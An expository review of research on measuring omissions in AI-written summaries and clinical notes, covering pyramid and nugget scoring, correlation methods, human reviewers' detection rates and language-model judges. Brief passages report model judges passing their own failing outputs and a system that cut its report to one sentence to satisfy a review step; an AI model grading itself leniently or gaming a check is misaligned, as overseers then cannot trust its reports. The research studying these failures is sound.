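In 2005, Harnly, Nenkova and colleagues automated only the matching, because they considered building a pyramid far more complex (*Automation of Summary Evaluation by the Pyramid Method*). Their program took every run of consecutive words in a sentence and found the most similar unit in a hand-made pyramid. It then chose the set of non-overlapping runs with the highest total similarity. Its scores correlated at 0.94 with human pyramid scores, compared with 0.81 for the best version of ROUGE.

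That correlation was calculated from only six points, the average scores of six journalism students over three sets of articles. Harnly and colleagues also used the same six students' scores to choose the best of many settings. When the program compared pairs of words instead of single words, the correlation fell to about −0.12.

*PyrEval* (Gao, Warner and Passonneau, 2018) automates both the writing and the matching of content units. The software splits the reference summaries into clauses, represents the meaning of each clause as a list of numbers, and groups similar clauses from different summaries into weighted units. It took about five minutes to build a pyramid from four human summaries and score 22 others. On NIST data from 2006 to 2010, the correlation between its scores and manual scores for a single set of articles averaged 0.41 to 0.55, depending on the year. Results for individual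 sets ranged from −0.14 to 0.89. Some units made little sense. One combined phrases about booster seats, back seats and crash tests, apparently because the software treated each compound as separate words.

Other researchers simplified the units. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these simpler versions of the pyramid method. In 2019, Shapira and colleagues stopped merging and weighting units. In 2021, Zhang and Bansal used software to cut a reference summary into short statements of who did what to whom. They then checked each statement against the new summary, using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

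### System-level and summary-level correlation

Researchers usually test an automatic score by its correlation with human scores, and they can calculate this correlation in two ways. For a system-level correlation, they average each system's automatic and human scores over all the sources, then correlate the two sets of averages. For a summary-level correlation, they correlate the automatic and human scores of different summaries of the same source, then average the correlations over the sources.

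Suppose three systems each summarise two reports, and each report has a list of ten facts. A human checker and an automatic checker count how many of the ten facts each summary contains.

| System | Report 1, human | Report 1, automatic | Report 2, human | Report 2, automatic | Average, human | Average, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
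| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The automatic checker's averages match the human's, so the system-level correlation is 1. But on each report, the checker puts the three summaries in the reverse of the human's order, so the summary-level correlation is −1. It finds seven omissions in system A's summary of report 1, while the human finds one. Real checkers aren't this bad, but averaging hides their mistakes in the same way.

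Even a perfect summary-level correlation wouldn't show that a checker had found the right omissions, because two checkers can give a summary the same total while marking different facts as missing, as the volunteers who matched pyramids in 2005 did. Researchers have to compare the verdicts unit by unit to find out whether the checker found the right ones.

### Do careful units beat simple ones?

Nawrath and colleagues compared several kinds of units on three collections of summaries that people had already scored with a pyramid method. The reference summaries averaged 21 words in PyrXSum and 64 in RealSumm, and were much longer in TAC09. The researchers used the same matching model for every kind of unit. The simplest units were whole sentences from the reference and random phrases of three to five words. The table gives correlations with the human scores.

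| Units | System level, all three collections | Summary level, PyrXSum | Summary level, RealSumm | Summary level, TAC09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUs written by people | 0.95–0.99 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Units written by GPT-4 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Who did what to whom | 0.92–0.98 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Whole sentences | 0.93–0.97 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Random phrases | 0.90–0.96 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

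The choice of units hardly matters for comparing systems, and even random phrases have a correlation of at least 0.90. SCUs are clearly better for comparing individual summaries when the summaries are short. A PyrXSum reference has only about two sentences, so using sentences as units puts several facts in each one. With the long summaries in TAC09, whole sentences do almost as well as SCUs.

The comparison somewhat favours the SCUs, because the human scores came from checking those same SCUs and the matching model had been trained on SCUs from an earlier collection. The top row therefore shows how well automatic matching works with the same list the human checkers used, and the rows below it show the effect of changing the list as well. Human raters found the GPT-4 units about as well written as the SCUs, so they must have missed whatever made the SCUs work better.

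All of these units came from reference summaries, so a person had already decided what was important, and GPT-4 only had to split that person's selection into units.

### Letting a model decide what is important

A harder test is to have a model write the list of content units from the source documents. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Great Nugget Recall*, using a system called AutoNuggetizer at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by NIST. TREC calls content units "nuggets". The systems being evaluated had to search a large collection of web pages and write answers of up to 400 words to questions such as how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. This task is close to summarising many documents for a reader with a stated question.

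AutoNuggetizer uses GPT-4o at every stage:

1. The model reads the relevant documents in batches and keeps updating a list of at most 30 facts, each up to 12 words long, with the most important first.
2. It labels each fact "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if the fact is useful but not essential.
3. The software keeps the top 20 facts.
4. The model reads each answer and decides whether it supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.

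The main score is the share of vital facts that the answer fully supports. If an answer fully supports six of ten vital facts and partly supports another three, it scores 0.6.

NIST assessors also did the work by hand for comparison. Writing a list from scratch took them about two and a half hours per question, and editing the model's draft took about an hour. They then matched the lists to answers from 45 systems without seeing the model's verdicts.

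Pradeep and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, as they would by chance. The fully automatic method's ranking of whole systems had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking from edited lists and human matching, or agreement on about 94% of pairs. For answers to a single question, the average tau was 0.490, or about 75% of pairs. When the model did only the matching and used the edited lists, the single-question figure rose to 0.662, or about 83%, so much of the disagreement about individual answers came from the automatic lists. Pradeep and colleagues consider the fully automatic method inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

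Editing a draft may also have made the assessors' lists more like the model's. The system-level tau was 0.887 when assessors edited drafts for 36 questions, but 0.727 when they wrote their own lists for 20. Only some of that drop came from using fewer questions, because edited lists still gave a tau of 0.826 with 20 questions.

A high system-level correlation can also come mainly from the weak systems, which any method can tell apart from the good ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a case in *DoGMaTiQ* where human and automatic assessments of 75 systems had a tau of 0.89, but only 0.51 among the top 20, which are the systems a developer most needs help comparing.

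Using more models didn't remove the problem. For TREC 2025, four models from three developers drafted lists, and one of the four, GPT-4.1, merged the drafts. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) again found that scores for vital facts agreed least with human scores when the whole process was automatic, and most when people had edited the list and the model did only the matching.

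The newest results show how much a score can depend on who wrote the list. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports official scores for 25 questions, each with one list written by people and one generated automatically. GPT-6.1 Sol did the matching for both. The median coverage of vital facts was 0.488 with the human lists and 0.155 with the automatic ones. For two of the questions, the human assessors hadn't marked any fact as vital.

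### Choosing units is harder than writing them

Li and colleagues separated choosing the units from writing them. Their units are questions with acceptable answers. For example, both 305 feet and 93 metres can be acceptable answers to "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, summarised each news document and wrote up to six questions about it. After merging duplicates, the researchers tried three ways of choosing 20 questions per topic. They used each set to rank 59 report-writing systems and compared the rankings with one based on human-written lists.

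| How the 20 questions were chosen | Agreement with human lists (tau) |
|---|---|
| By a classifier trained on human-written units | 0.734 |
| At random | 0.591 |
| By how often they came up in the documents | 0.541 |

All three methods drew on the same well-written questions, so their results differ because of how they selected from them. Choosing by frequency did slightly worse than choosing at random. The pyramid method also weights facts by frequency, but it counts how many people put a fact in a summary, whereas counting documents gives credit to any background that reporters routinely repeat. The best method learned from lists that people had written, so like the pyramid method, it relied on human judgements of importance.

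### How well do models match?

Matching is easier, but models still make errors. Using the edited TREC lists, NIST assessors judged 35.6% of the units fully present in the answers, while GPT-4o judged 27.2% fully present. Both judged 23.8% of the units fully present. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.65, similar to the agreement between the better pairs of volunteers who matched pyramids in 2005.

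When GPT-4o marked a unit as fully present, the assessor agreed about seven times out of eight. But GPT-4o did not give full credit for a third of the units the assessor had found, and often marked them as partly present. Treating every unit without full credit as an omission would therefore produce many false alarms.

A year later the error was in the opposite direction. Upadhyay and colleagues list scores for 20 systems whose output both people and a model had matched to the same edited lists. Every system scored higher when the model did the matching, and the average was about 0.34, compared with 0.25 when people did it. The model apparently gave credit for facts that the assessors thought were missing or incomplete, which would hide real omissions. The models and questions differed between the two years, and the assessors may also have become stricter. Whatever the cause, developers need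 to compare a model's matching with people's before they trust its counts.

Large failures are easy to catch. In 2026, one of the systems that Zendel and colleagues entered wrote a 922-word report about hiring software. When a reviewing step called for a citation in the opening sentence, the system returned only that sentence and accepted those 21 words as the finished report, which scored zero for coverage.

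A good list of content units may matter more than a powerful matching model. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), cheap and expensive models gave nearly the same marks to answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed parts of the marking guide and measured how much of the variation in marks came from differences between the answers rather than disagreement between graders. This share was 0.880 with the full guide, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. The models agreed when they had an answer key, but no people graded the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human examiner would give the same marks. The results suggest that much of the difficulty of grading is deciding what a good answer contains.

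### Shared blind spots

A model that writes both a summary and its content list may leave the same fact out of both, such as a patient's penicillin allergy. The summary could then get a perfect score, and more accurate matching wouldn't help, because the allergy isn't on the list.

Li and colleagues tested for a related effect. Ten of the 59 systems in their study used a method in which one of Meta's Llama models first writes a list of questions and the system then writes a report to answer them. When the researchers also used Llama to write the lists for scoring, these ten systems scored far higher relative to the others than they did with human lists. The tau between the Llama-list and human-list rankings was 0.319. Lists written by Claude did not raise the ten systems in this way, and the tau with the human-list ranking was 0.734.

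The inflated scores are good evidence of circularity, but the fall in tau probably has other causes too. Llama's questions were also less tailored to the reader's request. When the researchers compared the rankings with fully human scores instead, both kinds of list had a tau of 0.505, though Claude's lists ordered the top systems better. The ten systems also planned their reports around a list of questions, so they resembled the scoring method in more than the choice of model. An ordinary summariser might benefit less from sharing a model with the scoring method. A more direct test would be to find facts that people consider important but a model's lists leave out, and check whether that model's summaries omit them more often than other models' summaries do.

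The 2026 scores show a pattern that shared blind spots could also produce. These are some of the systems that Zendel and colleagues entered:

| Main model | Vital coverage, human lists | Vital coverage, automatic lists | Average words per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (best overall coverage) | 0.691 | 0.644 | 834 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (simplest version) | 0.679 | 0.630 | 883 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.627 | 0.390 | 613 |
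| GLM-5 | 0.550 | 0.288 | 754 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.460 | 0.139 | 389 |

The Sol systems lost about 5 percentage points when the lists were automatic, and the others lost between 24 and 32. The Sol systems wrote longer reports, and within a question, longer answers tended to score higher on the automatic lists (rank correlation 0.72), so a list with many detailed facts could explain much of the pattern. The automatic lists may also have contained the kinds of facts that Sol tends to include, but Zendel and colleagues don't name the model that wrote those lists, and Luna, from the same family as Sol, still lost 24 points.

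### Bias in matching

A model may also be too lenient when it checks its own work against a list. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", and counted how often models acting as judges passed outputs that had failed a requirement. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass their own outputs than those of unrelated models. On the simple writing instructions, 11 of 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

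The bias was much larger for code. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time overall, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. This may be due to repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when judging the code. Checking whether a summary mentions an allergy takes much less reasoning, so the effect there should be smaller, but Pombal and colleagues didn't test summaries. Taking a majority vote of judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

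Lin found no sign that models favoured their own family when they graded against an answer key. This is compatible with Pombal and colleagues' result, because Lin compared average marks across all answers, most of which were good, while Pombal and colleagues looked only at failures. A generous judge does the most harm when grading failures, which include omissions.

### What defenders of automatic lists reply

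Li and colleagues recommend basing the list on source documents and having a different family of models write it. In their experiment, documents alone were not enough, since the Llama lists came from documents and still inflated scores. Using a different family avoided the inflation. But the study of salience in 13 models found that models from different families can still share priorities, so a different family may remove only some of the blind spots.

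They also point out that people disagree about what belongs on a list, so an automatic list that differs from one person's isn't necessarily wrong. The differences tend to average out over ten or more topics. This is a good reason to use automatic lists to compare systems, but not to check a single summary, where there is nothing to average.

The strongest argument for using a language model is probably the labor it saves. At two and a half hours each, writing lists by hand for all 301 questions in the 2024 evaluation would have taken about 750 hours. AutoNuggetizer covered every question for the price of running the model.

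A compromise is to automate only the matching. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) notes that current models make this feasible while people keep control over what to match. Having people edit a model's draft of the list is cheaper than having them write it, and NIST assessors spent an hour on each draft, which suggests that they took the job seriously. But a missing unit is harder to notice than a bad one because it isn't on the page. An editor who notices that the allergy is missing has to know the record well enough to have listed it without the draft.

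## Do human reviewers find what is missing?

When a language model drafts a clinical note, the usual safeguard is that a clinician reads and signs it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial note-writing products on 142 simulated consultations and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the notes. Few studies have measured how many such errors a reviewer notices, and even fewer have counted omissions separately.

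### Physicians checking drafted messages

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, edited them as they saw fit, and "sent" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

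- a typo in the name of a medication;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the study classed the errors as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each one properly. The first two errors are evidently the inaccuracies and the last two the omissions. So 25% to 35% of the physicians caught each error, whichever kind it was. Five caught the ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one physician corrected all four errors, and that on average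 the physicians missed two-thirds of them.

Fox and colleagues infer that people, unlike the model judges they tested, may miss omissions no more often than other errors. They call the comparison only indicative, and the evidence is thin. Each kind of error appeared in just two messages, so the result could have changed if a typo had been easier to spot or a blood clot more obvious. The numbers are also small; if five of twenty physicians catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 47%.

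These omissions also differ from those in a summary. The physicians had to recognise a dangerous condition from a patient's message, as they would if they were writing the reply themselves, and then notice that the draft didn't warn about it. Someone checking a summary instead looks for facts that it failed to carry over from a long document. The ketoacidosis draft even contained a clue, because a physician who suspected the condition would see that the advice about stomach viruses was wrong.

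Still, the study is evidence against the claim that omissions are always harder to find. A wrong statement gives a checker something to look up, but that helps only if the checker looks it up. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Somebody who skims a draft and approves it will miss both kinds of error. Outdated vaccination advice also looks fine to a physician who doesn't know that the guidance has changed. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were good. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

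Drafts usually contain more omissions than other errors, so more omissions will get past reviewers even if they catch both kinds equally often. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. If a batch of notes has 70 omissions and 30 other errors, and the reviewer catches a third of each, about 47 omissions and 20 other errors remain.

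### Reviewing a summary beside its source

The timed reviews in *CARE* come closer to checking a summary. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of simulated consultations or hospital records, highlighting missing content and editing the summary. Each saw the software's flags in about half of their reviews, chosen at random.

In the 38 reviews without flags, the clinicians highlighted an average of 50.4% of the omissions on a list that GPT-5 drew up. One found 70%, another 63% and the third 20%, so a hospital relying on review would get very different protection depending on the reviewer.

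The same clinicians don't seem to have handled false content much better. Without flags, they removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences that GPT-5 labelled as unsupported. The comparison is rough because a clinician can rewrite a sentence without noticing what was wrong with it, and one of the three rewrote most summaries from scratch.

The 50.4% probably overstates how well the clinicians found omissions. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of these were on GPT-5's list. Judging by the reported reading times and the typical length of the documents, the sources averaged about 80 to 90 sentences, so the clinicians highlighted between 35% and 40% of the text. Highlighting that much at random would have found about the same percentage of the listed omissions. On this estimate, the clinicians did only somewhat better than chance.

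Another reason for caution is that nobody had a complete record of what was missing. GPT-5 decided which sentences were important with the help of a single human-written summary, so the list may lack facts that this summary left out. If reviewers tend to overlook the same facts, they found less than half of all the omissions, and Fox and colleagues treat the figure as an optimistic upper bound. But some of the highlighted sentences that weren't on the list may have been real omissions, in which case the clinicians' scores are too low.

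The list can't fully explain the clinicians' low scores, though. In a separate exercise, two clinicians labelled every sentence of a source for importance and for whether the summary covered it. The omissions implied by their labels matched GPT-5's fairly well, with an F1 of 0.80 for hospital records and 0.66 for consultations. The free-form reviews work out at an F1 of only about 0.2. The documents were different, and the reviewers may have had a looser idea of what was "important" when they only had to highlight it. But the gap suggests that clinicians judge omissions much more consistently when they have to decide about every sentence than when they search for whatever seems missing.

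### Shorter texts and easier errors

Radiologists proofreading reports do better. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 radiologists on Chinese emergency reports. According to Fox and colleagues, the radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the omissions, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. These omissions were missing words that a reader could detect without looking at the scan. For example, if a report of a fracture says "left" but not which bone, a reader can tell that a word is missing.

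The review article *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar test by Gertz and colleagues, who introduced omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. Those rates combine all four kinds of error, so the radiologists may have done worse on omissions. The reports were also short enough for the fastest radiologist to check one in 25 seconds.

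Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know exactly what they removed, but in everyday use they usually know only what reviewers noticed. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had 31 physicians evaluate 356 AI-drafted notes of clinic visits. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%, according to a later article in Medical Economics (2026). Omissions were the most common error they reported, so physicians clearly can notice missing content, and having been in the room probably helps. But without an independent record of each visit, the 18% doesn't show what share of the omissions they caught, which could be nearly all or only a small fraction.

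### Errors that reviewers can't agree on

A reviewer may also notice that a fact is missing and decide that it doesn't matter. Two studies by Bergman and colleagues, both from a company that sells note-writing software, show how much this judgement can affect the results. Fox and colleagues summarise them.

The first, *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes* (2026), used simulated consultations from five countries. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed at least about three-quarters of the faulty notes. If the clinicians were right, most of the automated reviewer's findings were false alarms or trivial. Bergman and colleagues published both figures without choosing between them. The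 company stands to benefit from the lower figure, but the higher one isn't necessarily more accurate.

Some of the gap may come from different standards. *One note in three* reports an experiment in which the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% when only the review instructions changed. A count of errors therefore means little unless the reader knows what the reviewers were told to count.

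The second study, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (2026), asked ten clinicians from outside the company whether errors flagged by an automated judge were genuine. The clinicians often disagreed, even though they didn't have to search for errors themselves. Their agreement with one another was only 0.24 on AC1, a chance-corrected scale related to kappa, and their agreement with the judge was about the same.

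The flags in that study covered documentation errors in general, but clinicians also disagree about omissions in particular. Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians the ten most likely omissions that their system found in each of 25 hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.84. The two therefore disagreed on about half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed. A reviewer's detection rate could change a lot depending on which of the two wrote the answer key.

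### Can a model help people find omissions?

If people find it hard to think of what is missing, a model could make suggestions for them to check. OpenAI researchers tested an early version of this idea in 2022. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in a summary. The summaries covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The researchers collected the training data in rounds:

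1. People wrote questions about more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, and answered them with short summaries. A model learned to do the same.
2. People judged whether the model's summaries had flaws, wrote critiques of the flawed ones, and wrote improved versions.
3. A new model learned from these examples and wrote critiques itself. People then marked whether each critique was valid and helpful.

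After every round, the researchers trained a model on all the data they had collected, so the same model learned both to write and to criticise summaries.

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In summaries deliberately written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. These figures combine all kinds of flaws, so they don't show how much the critiques helped with omissions. Some critiques did concern missing content. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. A person can check a suggestion like this quickly. The summary was also answering a question about the setting, which largely determined what was important and made omissions easier to find than in a general summary.

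The help may have replaced some of the reviewers' own searching. Assisted reviewers adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided reviewers found flaws. Since the assisted total was only about 50% higher, the assisted reviewers must have found roughly half as many flaws themselves as the unaided reviewers did. The model's critiques may have already covered the flaws they would have found, or the reviewers may have stopped looking sooner.

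Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models generate summaries, discriminate (tell whether a summary has a flaw) and critique (say what the flaw is). Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that critiquing was catching up with discriminating. They concluded that even large models may be able to detect flaws they don't describe. This is a particular problem for omissions, because a reviewer told only that a summary is flawed still has to work out which fact is missing. The models are now several generations old, so the gap may have changed.

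*CARE* describes a more recent attempt, using software designed to flag omissions separately from false statements. A model scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary, and the software flags sentences that score high enough on both. The table shows what share of GPT-5's list the software and the clinicians found.

| Share of listed omissions | Without flags | With flags |
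|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by clinicians, average | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Clinician 1 | 70% | 71% |
| Clinician 2 | 63% | 76% |
| Clinician 3 | 20% | 33% |
| Flagged by the software | – | 56.7% |
| Highlighted or flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The 79.0% in the bottom row is the study's main result, but it counts every listed omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians' own highlights rose by about 10 percentage points, which could be chance with so few reviews (p = 0.08). The figures also imply they left about a third of the correctly flagged omissions unhighlighted. They may have disagreed with those flags, or seen no point in highlighting sentences the software had already marked.

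But the flags don't seem to have made the clinicians stop searching, since they still found 22.3% of the listed omissions beyond those the software had flagged. The flags didn't measurably improve the finished summaries. When GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited versions, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. No clinician scored the edited summaries, so this result depends on the same model that wrote the list of omissions.

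## Do language-model judges find what is missing?

Few clinics could afford to have a clinician check every AI-written note line by line, so the usual automatic check is a language-model judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. The judge can compare the two in full, but it may not notice omissions. The simplest test measures whether it does, regardless of how important the missing information is.

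### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave language models two copies of a document, one complete and one missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. An ordinary file-comparison program could do the whole task. The benchmark tests only coverage, because the model is given the complete document and every missing line counts equally, so it never has to decide what matters.

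The models in the original study still made many mistakes. The table gives their F1 as a percentage.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2026 rerun | 98.6 | 100 | 23.4 or 44.7 |

Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores for missing lines were 56.9% lower on average. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a computer program even to someone who has never seen the original.

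Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the Transformer, the design behind most language models. A Transformer matches each piece of text against "keys", lists of numbers that stand for the other pieces it has read, and draws information from the best matches. A deleted line leaves no key in the edited copy, so the model has nothing there to match. When the researchers put visible markers in every gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation, but the markers also show how many gaps there are and where, which would help any reader.

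The bottom row of the table suggests that the Transformer design doesn't always prevent a model from finding what is missing. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing tests of AI systems, reran AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4. The model was almost perfect on poems and numbers. On code it found more than 92% of the missing lines with either of two prompts, but it still raised many false alarms, listing an average of 13 or 26 lines per case, depending on the prompt, when fewer than four were missing. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test. In a first attempt the combined scores for the two prompts were 59% and 71%. They rose to 92% and 96% after the researchers split the job into smaller batches and repeated those that failed basic checks.

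Claude Sonnet 4 and the top models on the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* all date from 2025. Models from 2026 can presumably do at least as well on poems and numbers. But a model that can find a missing line of verse may still fail to find a missing fact in a summary, because a summary rewords its source and rightly leaves most of it out.

### Notes with one fact removed

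Fox and colleagues tested judges on medical notes. They needed notes from which a particular fact was certainly missing, and existing reference notes were too faulty to supply them. They built their own in five steps:

1. A model reads the transcript of a consultation, without seeing any note, and lists the facts that a complete note should contain. Three further model calls check the list.
2. Models repair the reference note until it matches the list. This becomes the intact note.
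3. The researchers map every place where the intact note states each fact. About a third of the facts appear more than once.
4. They remove one fact, either completely or so that a trace of it remains.
5. Models from different developers check that the fact has gone as intended and that the note still reads naturally.

The last check rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere in the note or the note no longer read well. Removing a fact from a real note is evidently harder than deleting a line from a poem.

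The result was 500 pairs of notes, each an intact note and a copy with exactly one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. The main results use 495 of the pairs, including 293 with omissions. In 150 of those 293, nothing remains of the missing fact. In 86 a fragment remains, and in 57 the fact still appears elsewhere in the note.

The first measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge scores a note with an omission below the intact version of the same note, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. This measure overstates how well a judge would do in real use, where there is no intact version to compare against. The second measure therefore considers each note separately. It compares the detection rate, which is the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags, with the false-alarm rate, which is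 the share of intact notes that it flags.

### Eight ways of asking

The researchers built eight simple judges from one GPT model by combining three two-way choices. Each judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also checked that nothing important was missing. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the answers combined.

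| The judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
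| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and omissions | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and omissions | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Half of them were not told to look for omissions, so their failure to find any proves little. The judges in the bottom four rows were told to look, and they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

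These low scores mostly reflect ties. The judge in the seventh row gave both notes the same score in 63% of the omission pairs, preferred the intact note in 27%, and preferred the flawed one in 10%.

None of the eight judges was useful on single notes. The two yes/no judges that looked for omissions flagged about 40% of the notes that had one, but also about 32% of the intact notes, so a clinician who received those flags would soon stop reading them.

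More elaborate judges did little better. One used a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples about omissions and scored 0.639. G-Eval, a method that scores several qualities of a text separately, scored 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on other errors. Serious omissions were somewhat easier to find. The best of the eight simple judges scored 0.683 on facts graded critical and 0.568 on peripheral ones.

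The results for added and altered content have some outside support, because the same judge scored 0.827 on a separate collection of errors labelled by physicians. No comparable collection exists for omissions, so the omission results depend on Fox and colleagues' own decisions about what a note should contain.

### Why rewording and voting didn't help

A judge can always catch more omissions by flagging more notes, so a change is an improvement only if it raises detection without a matching rise in false alarms. Almost nothing the researchers tried did this.

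Telling the judge to look for omissions as well as unsupported statements improved paired discrimination by 0.05 on average. Switching from yes/no answers to scores improved it by about the same amount, and voting over eight answers instead of using one improved it by 0.04. Voting only averages out random errors, so it doesn't help if the judge overlooks the same missing allergy every time.

The researchers' company uses a judge whose instructions include the statement that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The paired score was still only 0.556.

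The researchers also used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model analyze the mistakes and propose a new version, and keeps the versions that score better. In the main experiment, it learned from 45 consultations and used another 20 to choose the best prompts. The researchers then tested those prompts on 47 consultations that GEPA had not seen. The best new prompt for a single overall score gained 0.004 on the 47, far less than the variation between runs. Another prompt gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 but lost 2.3 on the 47, so a developer who tested only on the 20 would have adopted a change that didn't work.

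In all these attempts, the judge still faced the same open question. Fox and colleagues argue that they failed because an omission leaves nothing in the summary for a judge to point to.

### Listing the facts first

An earlier run of GEPA had produced something more interesting. Its winning prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each of them. The researchers had independently designed a system that did the same thing in separate steps:

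1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes duplicated or unsupported facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model makes a presence check for each fact.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A simpler version without the grading scored 0.786 for paired discrimination on 131 omissions from the 47 unseen consultations. The best of the eight simple judges scored between 0.531 and 0.649 on the same notes over three runs.

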